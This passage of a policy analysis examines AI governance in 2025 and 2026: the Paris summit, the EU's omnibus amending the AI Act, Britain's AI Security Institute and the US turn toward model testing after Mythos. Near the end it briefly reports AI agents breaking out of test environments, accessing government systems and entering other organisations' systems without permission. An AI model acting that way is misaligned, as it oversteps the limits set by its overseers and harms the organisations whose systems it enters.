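He did not have to persuade his hosts that AI was an opportunity, because Macron had given an optimistic speech about investment the day before. Macron also promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The word "resynchronize" suggests that American deregulation had strengthened an argument Macron had been making since 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the Paris summit was partly an adjustment to politics after the election, and admits he underestimated how quickly governments were changing their priorities.

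Two weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the race seem much closer by releasing a cheap, openly available model that could rival OpenAI's at reasoning. It had apparently needed far fewer advanced chips than people had thought necessary. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). One influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

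DeepSeek's success gave Europeans a new reason to think they could compete. If a company could do so well with fewer chips, France might also catch up, and Neuillé suggested that growing interest in economical open models could help Mistral. Americans, meanwhile, had new cause to fear losing their lead, so both wanted to build faster. This may explain some of the urgency in Paris, although the French had settled the agenda long before.

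### A reason or a vocabulary?

Critics had attacked the Bletchley summit in terms that the French organisers later used. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that many people in industry, universities and civil society had rejected its focus as "overly narrow". Within days, the French think tank IRIS made a similar complaint under a title that included the words "smart lobbying". Its *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) said that the British organisers had concentrated on the most extreme risks when many other issues needed attention, such as making models reliable and preventing manipulation. If such criticism persuaded France to demote catastrophic risk, the rivalry did real damage at the Paris summit.

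There is some evidence that criticism of the Bletchley summit gave the French hosts a reason to broaden the agenda. Bouverot said in July 2024 that representatives of civil society and of many countries were telling her, loudly and clearly, that they wanted access to AI and to help develop it. She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean for ordinary citizens. The tracks on work and public interest AI addressed complaints about Bletchley, and the organisers consulted hundreds of outside groups. Without the critics, France might well have held a narrower summit about innovation and investment.

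However, Bouverot's reason for removing "Safety" from the name applies to both agendas. She said that the word drew attention to risks, without distinguishing between kinds of risk. When the podcast's host called bias an overwhelming issue around the world and asked how much time she spent worrying about it, Bouverot agreed that it was one, then talked about the shortage of women in AI and her wish for the photographs from Paris to be more balanced. This was a brief answer in a friendly interview, and her commission had taken discrimination more seriously, but it does not suggest that the rights agenda inspired the change of name.

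The summit statement also suggests that the hosts did not drop extinction to make room for present harms. If they had, it would probably contain at least one specific promise about biased or intrusive systems. Its commitments are to study jobs and energy and to widen access to AI. These respond to some of the critics, but they also suited France, which had nuclear power to sell to data centres and a start-up that needed customers.

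The criticism of Bletchley, then, mostly gave France language for a change it already had its own reasons to make. The hosts could talk about inclusion as the critics had, and could dismiss loss of control as science fiction, knowing that respected researchers had done the same. This probably made the change easier to defend. But a government trying to help a smaller company catch up could see without academic critics that safety rules might protect the leading companies. Even if the two camps had got along perfectly since 2022, France would still have had Mistral, its suspicion of American dominance and its fear of falling behind.

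### What the advocates might have won

By the summer of 2024 the summit's theme was settled, because it followed from interests Macron had pursued for years. Smaller questions stayed open longer. For example, the organisers could have given the companies an hour on the main stage to explain how they had kept their promises from Seoul. Bouverot had said she wanted to take stock of those promises, the companies had mostly written their frameworks, and the session would not have endangered any investment.

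Both camps had reasons to ask for it. Catastrophic-risk groups wanted to compare the frameworks, and rights groups could have asked why most frameworks ignored discrimination. A joint request might have succeeded, and the rivalry may have made one less likely. Even then, the loss would have been small because the promises were voluntary and the companies set their own thresholds.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's RUSI commentary advises against closer cooperation of this kind at later summits. He argues that combining extreme risks with other harms to society and with questions of diversity and inclusion would confuse separate issues, probably increase the tension between the two camps and produce weak results for both. He prefers a dedicated process for the most advanced models, partly because a narrow focus would appeal more to the United States. Arnold and Toner had given the opposite advice six months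 earlier. The Paris summit gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's view some support, because its broad agenda produced a statement that imposed no obligations. But his plan also needed American goodwill, and Vance had just shown that there was little of it even for an agenda limited to safety.

### From Paris to Delhi

In June 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Canada and issued a statement on AI and prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in it. In their 2023 code of conduct, the leaders had asked developers to test for biological threats and to consider whether models could copy themselves. In the 2025 statement, they worried mainly about AI's demands on power grids and about people and countries being left out of the technological revolution. They mostly ignored the possibility that AI could malfunction or be misused. Trump was in office by then,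 so this change is easier to attribute to him than the design of the Paris summit is.

Some international work on risk continued outside these meetings. In August 2025 Kraus pointed to joint testing for AI threats by several national safety institutes, an agreement between the Canadian and British institutes, and the first talks on AI between Britain and China. But he thought such efforts were increasingly the exception.

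India had co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Macron told his hosts that after "action" and "impact" the real name should be "AI together", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*. He called for an alternative to a race based on size and money, with more attention to sovereignty, inclusion and responsibility. Bouverot said that holding the summit in India showed that AI did not belong to a few nations or corporations, according to the summary of her speech in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026). The French were still describing their policy much as they had in 2024. Some observers wanted the summits to return to their original purpose. The European's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* urged academics to put risk, ethics and governance back at the top of the agenda when Switzerland hosts in 2027.

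## Industry pressure and the simplification of EU rules

Macron told the Paris summit in February 2025 that Europe would simplify its rules. That same month the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, announced it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to harmonise national rules on compensation for people harmed by AI. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of faulty software can rarely see how it works, and so can rarely prove a company was at fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful result.

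Liability was on Arnold and Toner's list of policies that both camps could support, so both agendas lost something when the Commission withdrew the liability directive. But the Commission can withdraw its own proposals, and legislators never voted on whether to keep this one. To save the directive, a coalition would have had to get it passed earlier or win over a Commission that was about to make lighter regulation central to its economic policy. Opponents of the withdrawal published an open letter in April. By July, 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) described the withdrawal as something that had already happened.

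### From a pause to an amendment

The July letter was mainly about a newer threat to the AI Act. The Act was already law, so companies that disliked it were asking the EU to "stop the clock" before more of its rules took effect. Poland, which chaired meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2025, had suggested this in June. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, and warned that unclear and overlapping rules could make Europe less competitive in AI. The Commission declined, for the time being, to offer a general grace period.

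Six days later, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent the Commission the letter that 5Rights published. They opposed any delay. Companies were complaining that the technical standards they needed were late, and the signatories replied that industry's own representatives were mainly responsible.

By November the Commission had accepted the case for a delay and added other changes. On the 19th it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, along with a second omnibus (a single bill that amends several laws) on data and privacy law. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Commission did not assess the likely effects separately because it regarded the amendments as technical.

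The bill needed the approval of the Parliament and of the Council, where national governments meet. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's two responsible committees adopted theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. The committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026), and the full Parliament approved it on 16 June.

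The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The approaching deadline helped the supporters of delay, because if the talks had failed, companies would have had to follow the rules before the standards for them were ready. Even legislators who disliked the omnibus therefore had a reason to want a quick agreement.

### The law as adopted

The table compares the original Act and the Commission's proposal with the final text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

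| Subject | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply six months after standards are ready, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply 12 months after standards are ready, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
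| Systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules | Companies register them publicly | No registration | Registration with less information |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies take steps to support it |
| Use of sensitive data to find bias | Open to providers of high-risk systems | Open to providers and users of any system or model | The same, but only where strictly necessary |
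| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Mostly under machinery law |
| Duties on models with systemic risk | Apply from 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for products, but some systems will be exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules require checks on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. They do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly, and selling one unit in time exempts the whole model line. A company that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to new employers for years without meeting the requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written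 jointly by European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, warns that this gives companies an incentive to release products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if they were on the market before the rules applied.

Rights groups fought hardest over the registration clause. A company whose product is on the list of high-risk uses can escape most of the rules by deciding for itself that the product poses no significant risk. In return, the original Act required the company to record that decision in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement and estimated that doing so would save €100 per company. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* pointed out that authorities would no longer notice if companies claimed 3,000 exemptions in one country and six in another.

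The final law keeps the database entry, but companies no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. A rejected job applicant could therefore find out that the employer's software was exempt, but not why. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The AI literacy rule had applied since February 2025, when few other parts of the Act did. It required companies to make sure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

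The loss on machinery was more complicated. The Commission must write safety requirements for AI into the separate machinery law by August 2028, and these must give people as much protection as the AI Act would have. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and is a poor tool against bias, opaque decisions or the surveillance of workers. The AI Act separately lists software that manages or monitors workers as high-risk, so the damage may be smaller than EDRi fears. The omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component" for products in general. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone.

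The change on sensitive data is hard to count as a loss, because it helps one part of the rights agenda, fighting discrimination, while putting another, privacy, at risk. A bank has to know which applicants are Roma to find out whether its software treats them unfairly, but a record of who is Roma is itself dangerous. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation* lists race, health and sexual orientation among the data that developers of any AI system may now use to detect and correct bias. Developers must show that no other data would do, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. EDRi still worries that the practice will become routine, particularly in systems outside the high-risk category, which regulators hardly supervise.

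Rights advocates kept some protections and gained a new one. Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk systems must still assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, although industry had pressed to end this duty. Legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. EDRi accepted that the harms were real but thought legislators had rushed the text.

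### Why the model rules survived

The omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. It also did not change when the Commission's powers to enforce them begin, which The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* gives as 2 August 2026.

It made one small change to the codes of practice that explain the duties. The Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act, but it still publishes a judgement on whether the code is adequate, and companies can still rely on a code judged adequate. Other changes gave the EU's AI Office more power to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, inspect premises, and fine companies that break the rules.

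The rights agenda therefore bore most of the loss. The strongest protections the rights camp had won, in hiring, credit, policing and welfare, will take effect late and with less public information. Both agendas lost the liability directive, but the catastrophic-risk agenda kept its main European law.

The chief executives had wanted a pause for general-purpose models too, but they did not get one. Timing is a likely reason. When the Commission published its proposal, the duties on models had been in force for three months and companies had a finished code to follow, despite their long dispute with the drafters over its contents. Most high-risk duties had not yet started, as the Council of the EU copy of the proposal confirms, and they still lacked standards. Legislators could still weaken rules already in force, as they did with the literacy rule about 17 months after it began to apply.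 The number of companies affected probably mattered as well. Only a few developers train models with systemic risk, and most of them are foreign, whereas the high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, used the EU's transparency register to estimate the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying. They put it at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta spent the most, at €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). Pisonero Hernández's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (2026)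 uses a narrower count and puts large technology companies at €73 million, compared with €66.7 million for banks. These sums cover lobbying on every EU law that interests the companies, including privacy and online platform laws, so they show the industry's capacity to lobby but not how much it spent on the AI Act.

Company demands are better evidence. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares them with the Commission's proposal and finds close matches. The final law matches the demands less closely.

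Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards were ready. CCIA later asked for fixed dates instead, which Niestadt gives as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators adopted those dates, but this doesn't show that CCIA dictated them, because the Commission had already named both as its latest possible deadlines and the Council had its own reasons to prefer certainty. Meta had asked for a pause of the whole Act and did not get it.

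DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration databases. Another association, Dot Europe, asked only to end registration for systems that companies had exempted. The Commission proposed this, but the Parliament and the Council reversed most of it. Google had more success when it asked the Commission to let developers of all AI systems and general-purpose models use sensitive data to counter bias. The final law allows this, under stricter conditions than the Commission had proposed.

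The clearest case of industry influence is machinery, which the Commission had not proposed to move out of the AI Act. In March 2026 several business organisations asked legislators to regulate AI in products through each industry's own laws. EDRi says that pressure from industry and the German government made machinery the main battleground of the final talks. The official explanation is that the AI Act and machinery law might overlap and that machinery has a "specific nature", but the same could be said of medical devices or toys, which stayed under the AI Act. European manufacturers, backed by a powerful government, won a concession that American technology companies, with larger lobbying budgets, did not win for general-purpose models.

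### The Commission's own reasons

A law may resemble a company's request because officials wanted the same thing for other reasons, so the resemblance does not prove that the company caused the law. The Commission had a good reason for some delay. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the details to technical standards. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching requirement. Without one, the maker of an exam-marking program has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is enough, and the regulator may disagree.

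Those standards were late, and several governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Small-business groups wanted the rules to wait for the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE, who was not lobbying for a company, thought a longer timetable was reasonable. The Commission also believed it had underestimated the cost of compliance. It expected the omnibus to save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of the savings would come from changing the literacy rule, and most of the rest from the delay.

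EDRi answers that the Commission should have supplied guidance and money instead of reopening the law. That would have been good advice in 2024, but by early 2026, with the rules due in August, some postponement was hard to avoid. The late standards do not explain the rest of the package, though. They had nothing to do with the attempt to end registration. A shorter delay was also possible, and legislators did not have to exempt products that companies released during the delay.

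### Washington, competitiveness and the 2024 elections

The Trump administration also wanted weaker European rules. In September 2025, more than 40 organisations and individuals urged the Commission to resist American threats of sanctions over EU digital laws (AlgorithmWatch, *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats*, 2025). US officials were accusing the EU of discriminating against American companies and attacking free speech. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the administration also backed the campaign to delay the AI Act.

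Most of this evidence comes from campaigners who opposed the omnibus, and the outcome is only partly consistent with it. The rules on general-purpose models survived, although they fall mainly on American companies and should have been among the first to go if Washington had dictated the changes. German machine builders, meanwhile, got an exception. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to offer a delay, but it does not explain which rules legislators chose to weaken.

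The EU's own competitiveness programme explains more. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, argued in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding European companies back. In November 2024, two months before Trump took office, European leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest Declaration. An analysis from Fudan University treats the declaration as one origin of the omnibus. The Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages since February 2025. They cover farming, chemicals, defence, cars and food safety, among other subjects (EEAS, *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, 2026).

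The Commission was reopening rules across the economy, which is a serious problem for the rivalry claim. Its first simplification package weakened the EU's laws on corporate sustainability, and nobody blames that on a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Even if the two camps had been close allies, the Commission would almost certainly have looked for savings in the AI Act, which was new and expensive and still lacked standards.

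The European elections of June 2024 strengthened parties that wanted less regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Meta had met far-right members of the new Parliament 38 times by January 2026, compared with one such meeting in the whole previous term. However, Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Patriots for Europe group tried to have the deal rejected and that the conservative ECR group planned to abstain, complaining that it did too little for AI development. Most of the votes in favour must therefore have come from parties nearer the centre. The elections may still have influenced them, since the centre-right could threaten to seek a majority further to the right if the left refused to compromise.

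### Where the catastrophic-risk groups stood

Rights groups organised on a large scale. Shortly before the proposal came out, 127 organisations and trade unions signed Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, which called the coming omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In February 2026, about 60 organisations, public bodies and individuals signed the letter on registration. EDRi's *Reject the proposals to undermine transparency in the AI Act* (2026) urged legislators to reject the whole omnibus or at least restore the registration duty.

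The Future Society, part of the catastrophic-risk camp, signed the July 2025 letter against stopping the clock, alongside EDRi, Amnesty International and the consumer organisation BEUC. It signed neither of the later statements. The Future of Life Institute, from the same camp, signed none of the three.

An organisation's failure to sign the statement by the 127 groups is weak evidence of indifference. Organisations often lobby privately, and the statement also covered privacy law, working conditions and the environment, on which a group devoted to AI risk may have no position. The Future of Life Institute did not object in principle to the rules at stake. During the negotiations on the original Act, it warned that letting companies police themselves would not protect health, safety or fundamental rights (Future of Life Institute, 2023). It also opposed loopholes that would let developers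 of general-purpose systems avoid their duties by declaring that the systems should not be used for high-risk purposes. The later campaign for registration reflected much the same distrust of companies' own declarations.

The institute may have put its effort elsewhere. One of its researchers wrote a guide to how the Commission will enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which suggests an interest in the part of the Act that the omnibus spared, although a single guide is weak evidence of what the institute lobbied for. There is no sign that catastrophic-risk groups offered to give up the high-risk rules to save the rules on general-purpose models. Rights groups did not try to give up the model rules either. The 127 organisations demanded that the Commission stop any reopening of the AI Act, which would have protected the duties on models as well.

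Even so, this alliance was looser than the one in Washington in June 2025, when groups from both camps signed the same letter against the ban on state AI laws. The Europeans also had a harder task than the American groups, who had to get one unpopular clause removed, because the bill they opposed also solved a real problem with the standards.

### Whether another result was possible

The Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Even if every member who abstained had voted against it, the omnibus would have passed by 423 to 231. Many of those members were unlikely to join a campaign by either camp, because they wanted more deregulation. Members of the Greens and the Left thought that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but they were a small minority. By the definition used here, the decision to pass an omnibus was not open in June 2026, and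 the lopsided committee vote in March suggests that it had not been open for some time.

The exception for machinery was more contested, since legislators rejected the wider demand to move other products too. But the pressure for the exception came from German industry and the German government. A group known for warning about uncontrollable AI had no obvious influence over either, and the trade unions that had influence were already on the rights groups' side.

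Registration was the most open of the disputed clauses, because opponents of its deletion changed the result, with help from outside civil society. The EU's data protection authorities had opposed the deletion in January 2026, and the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, thought companies should not keep such decisions to themselves. By 18 March, both the Council and the Parliament's committees had restored a shorter form of registration. In April, rights groups asked for the full version in EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), but both institutions had already agreed to leave out the companies' reasons and the list of countries.

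A broader coalition would therefore have had to act in January or February. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society could have argued that regulators need to know why a company considers its product harmless, since the two camps hardly differ on this point. That might have kept the reasons public, but adding two names to a letter with about 60 signatories would probably not have been enough without separate meetings and some pressure on governments. If the catastrophic-risk camp's absence hurt the rights agenda in the omnibus, it most likely did so through the loss of those two items in the database. Nobody has shown that the groups stayed away because of the rivalry.

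## What comparisons between countries and the reversal of 2026 show

In each case so far, a defender of the rivalry claim can answer that the quarrel weakened the advocates in ways nobody recorded. Comparing places and dates is one way to check this. If the rivalry was the main cause of the policy retreat, governments should have retreated less where the two camps hardly competed, and safeguards should have begun to return after the camps started working together.

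Suppose two countries elect similar governments and face the same lobbyists, but advocates quarrel bitterly in only one. If only that country drops its safeguards, the quarrel is a plausible cause. If both drop them, a retreat can happen without a quarrel, although the quarrel may still have made the retreat worse in the country that had one.

The versions of the claim also imply different outcomes. If division caused the losses, both agendas should have shrunk wherever the camps fought. If one agenda displaced the other, it should have gained what the other lost. And if association with the rights agenda hurt catastrophic-risk policy, that policy should have revived once officials could present it without mentioning fairness.

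### Britain's retreat under a centre-left government

A move to the right cannot explain why Britain delayed its AI legislation, because its government, unlike that of the United States, had moved to the left. The centre-left Labour Party took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Kraus notes that in the first half of 2025 it kept delaying the legislation but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan.

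On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation.

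Kyle said his department was already dealing with those matters in other ways. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce bias and discrimination, and it worked on methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. But supporting projects is a poor substitute for testing the models. Under the new instructions, the institute might well test whether a model helps criminals make fraudulent benefit claims, but it would have much less reason to test whether the same model wrongly flags claimants with foreign names as likely fraudsters.

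The catastrophic-risk agenda lost almost nothing at the institute. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, which the organisers in Paris had just moved to a side event, and warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Some harms that rights groups care about therefore stayed in the institute's remit, but only those the government could treat as crimes.

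The Ada Lovelace Institute, which in 2023 had reported complaints that the Bletchley summit was too narrow, objected to the removal of bias from the AI Security Institute's remit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, focused instead on the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She welcomed signs that it might investigate the risks of using frontier models for defence, since attackers can exploit such models and extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that superficial checks would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. In her statement she did not mention bias or blame the catastrophic-risk camp. She asked for stricter security testing, which most of that camp also wanted.

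Britain's institute looks more like displacement than any other case, because it kept one agenda and dropped most of the other. But Kyle did not say that work on bias was taking staff or money from work on security, and there is no sign that catastrophic-risk groups asked him to drop it. His choice of topics suggests that the Trump administration's views influenced him. The administration objected most to AI policy on bias and free speech, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Kyle did not mention Washington in his letter, so this is an inference from the timing and the wording. Displacement also does not explain the delayed bill, which would have served the catastrophic-risk agenda.

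The delay still mattered in late 2026. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described a body that keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but has to be cautious as calls for regulation grow. The institute has no legal right to examine a model, so if a company declines to provide one, officials can complain but cannot compel it.

In October 2026 the government promised better protection against AI risks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the Cabinet Office issued jointly with the institute and the national cyber security agency. The plans included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

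A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members are Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs, identified much larger gaps. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten, including the missing power over access to models. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports, a power to stop dangerous systems, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and that such incidents had damaged public trust. The report also has a chapter on digital rights. Several of its subjects match the proposals that Arnold and Toner had thought both camps could support, but the committee gave the incidents as its reason for urgency.

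### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea had both recently led international work on AI risk. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group wrote its code of conduct for developers, and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit in 2024. Both also planned safety institutes. Kraus nevertheless counts them as part of the 2025 turn towards promotion. Japan passed a law that has the promotion of AI research, development and use in its title and sets no penalties for companies. Some commentators called South Korea's new law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU AI Act.

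That comparison shows little, because hardly any country has regulated AI as heavily as the EU. "Retreat" also poorly describes a country adding a law. South Korea's law places duties on companies that provide high-impact AI, and some on developers of very large models. Its parliament passed the law in December 2024, before Trump took office, although the government promulgated it in January.

Nobody has measured how far the two camps competed in these countries. The best-known disputes, such as those over the pause letter and Bletchley, were in English and mostly among Americans and Britons. Roytburg and Miller, like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, measured the distance between academic fields and did not compare countries. The rivalry was probably weaker in Tokyo and Seoul, but this is a guess based on the absence of famous quarrels there, and local disputes may have gone unnoticed abroad.

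If the guess is right, Japan is evidence against the rivalry as a main cause, because its government chose to promote AI without a rivalry among critics. But it is weak evidence. The division argument compares rivalry with an alliance, and a country where neither camp is well organised has no alliance either. Japan may lack penalties only because few people were asking for them.

### Mythos and the American reversal

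In March 2026, the United States had a president who disliked regulation, a race with China and an industry that spent heavily on lobbying. In May it still had all of these, but its policy had begun to change. Between those dates, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and had limited its release for that reason. Such a model could help a bank or hospital repair its systems, or help a criminal shut them down.

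The announcement alarmed officials. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities while Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up. So the government could not solve the problem by dealing with one cautious company. White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to vet new models. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid more drastic measures and partly to get the new tools to defenders quickly.

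On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do, and that some tests can take place in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, so the agreements largely expanded work that had survived the retreat. The alarm over Mythos made that work more important, but the government could act within weeks because it already had a body with staff, methods and contacts in the companies.

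The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested on television that companies might release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) observed in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration was close to adopting policies much like those it had attacked. She also noted that officials justified the new tests by citing immediate threats to national security and said less about ethics or existential danger.

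The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than Hassett's comparison implied. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. It also creates a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws. Participation is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported that both the May draft and the final text rule out a compulsory licensing system.

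The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump put off signing it because he feared it would slow American companies in their race with China. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had opposed the draft, while OpenAI had supported it. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. Fear of the new models seems to explain why there was an order, and industry pressure and the race with China explain much of its weakness.

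The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, pointed out that the order does not specify what happens if the testers have not finished after 30 days or if they disagree with the company. One of the three agencies in charge of designing the tests, the one that protects critical infrastructure from cyber attacks, had lost a third of its staff under Trump. The government was also less restrained than the word "voluntary" in the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the version for the public, so a company might reasonably wonder what would happen if it refused to take part.

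### Did peace between the camps bring the safeguards back?

Federal policy on frontier models seems to have begun recovering because of Mythos rather than because the two camps cooperated. The camps worked together against the ban on state AI laws in June 2025, and the recovery began about ten months later, which seems to fit the rivalry claim. But the administration did not soften in between. It published the Action Plan in July 2025 and attacked state AI laws by executive order in December. After Mythos, it signed new testing agreements within weeks. Those tests concerned only national security, whereas a government yielding to an alliance of both camps would probably have offered something to each.

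The association argument fits these events better. Officials who had complained about "AI safety" accepted tests of dangerous models once they could describe the tests as security work, and nobody asked them to accept fairness rules at the same time. However, Lutnick had already renamed the centre and adopted the language of national security in June 2025, ten months before Mythos, and no policy of pre-release review followed. Separation from the rights agenda may have made it easier for Republicans to act in 2026, but it had not been enough to make them act.

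Mythos also affected Congress. Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a federal AI bill that would override state laws. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reports that Lori Trahan agreed to join him because of the model's cyber capabilities. They published their draft two days after Trump's June order. The narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with five original cosponsors. It would have set heavier duties for larger developers and required assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

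The dangers became more concrete over the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In September Ted Cruz, who had called the AI Safety Institute "radical" two years earlier, was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. People close to the talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). These events apparently moved Cruz further than any campaign by the two camps had.

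*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. But Roll Call's account of the same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), described little consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

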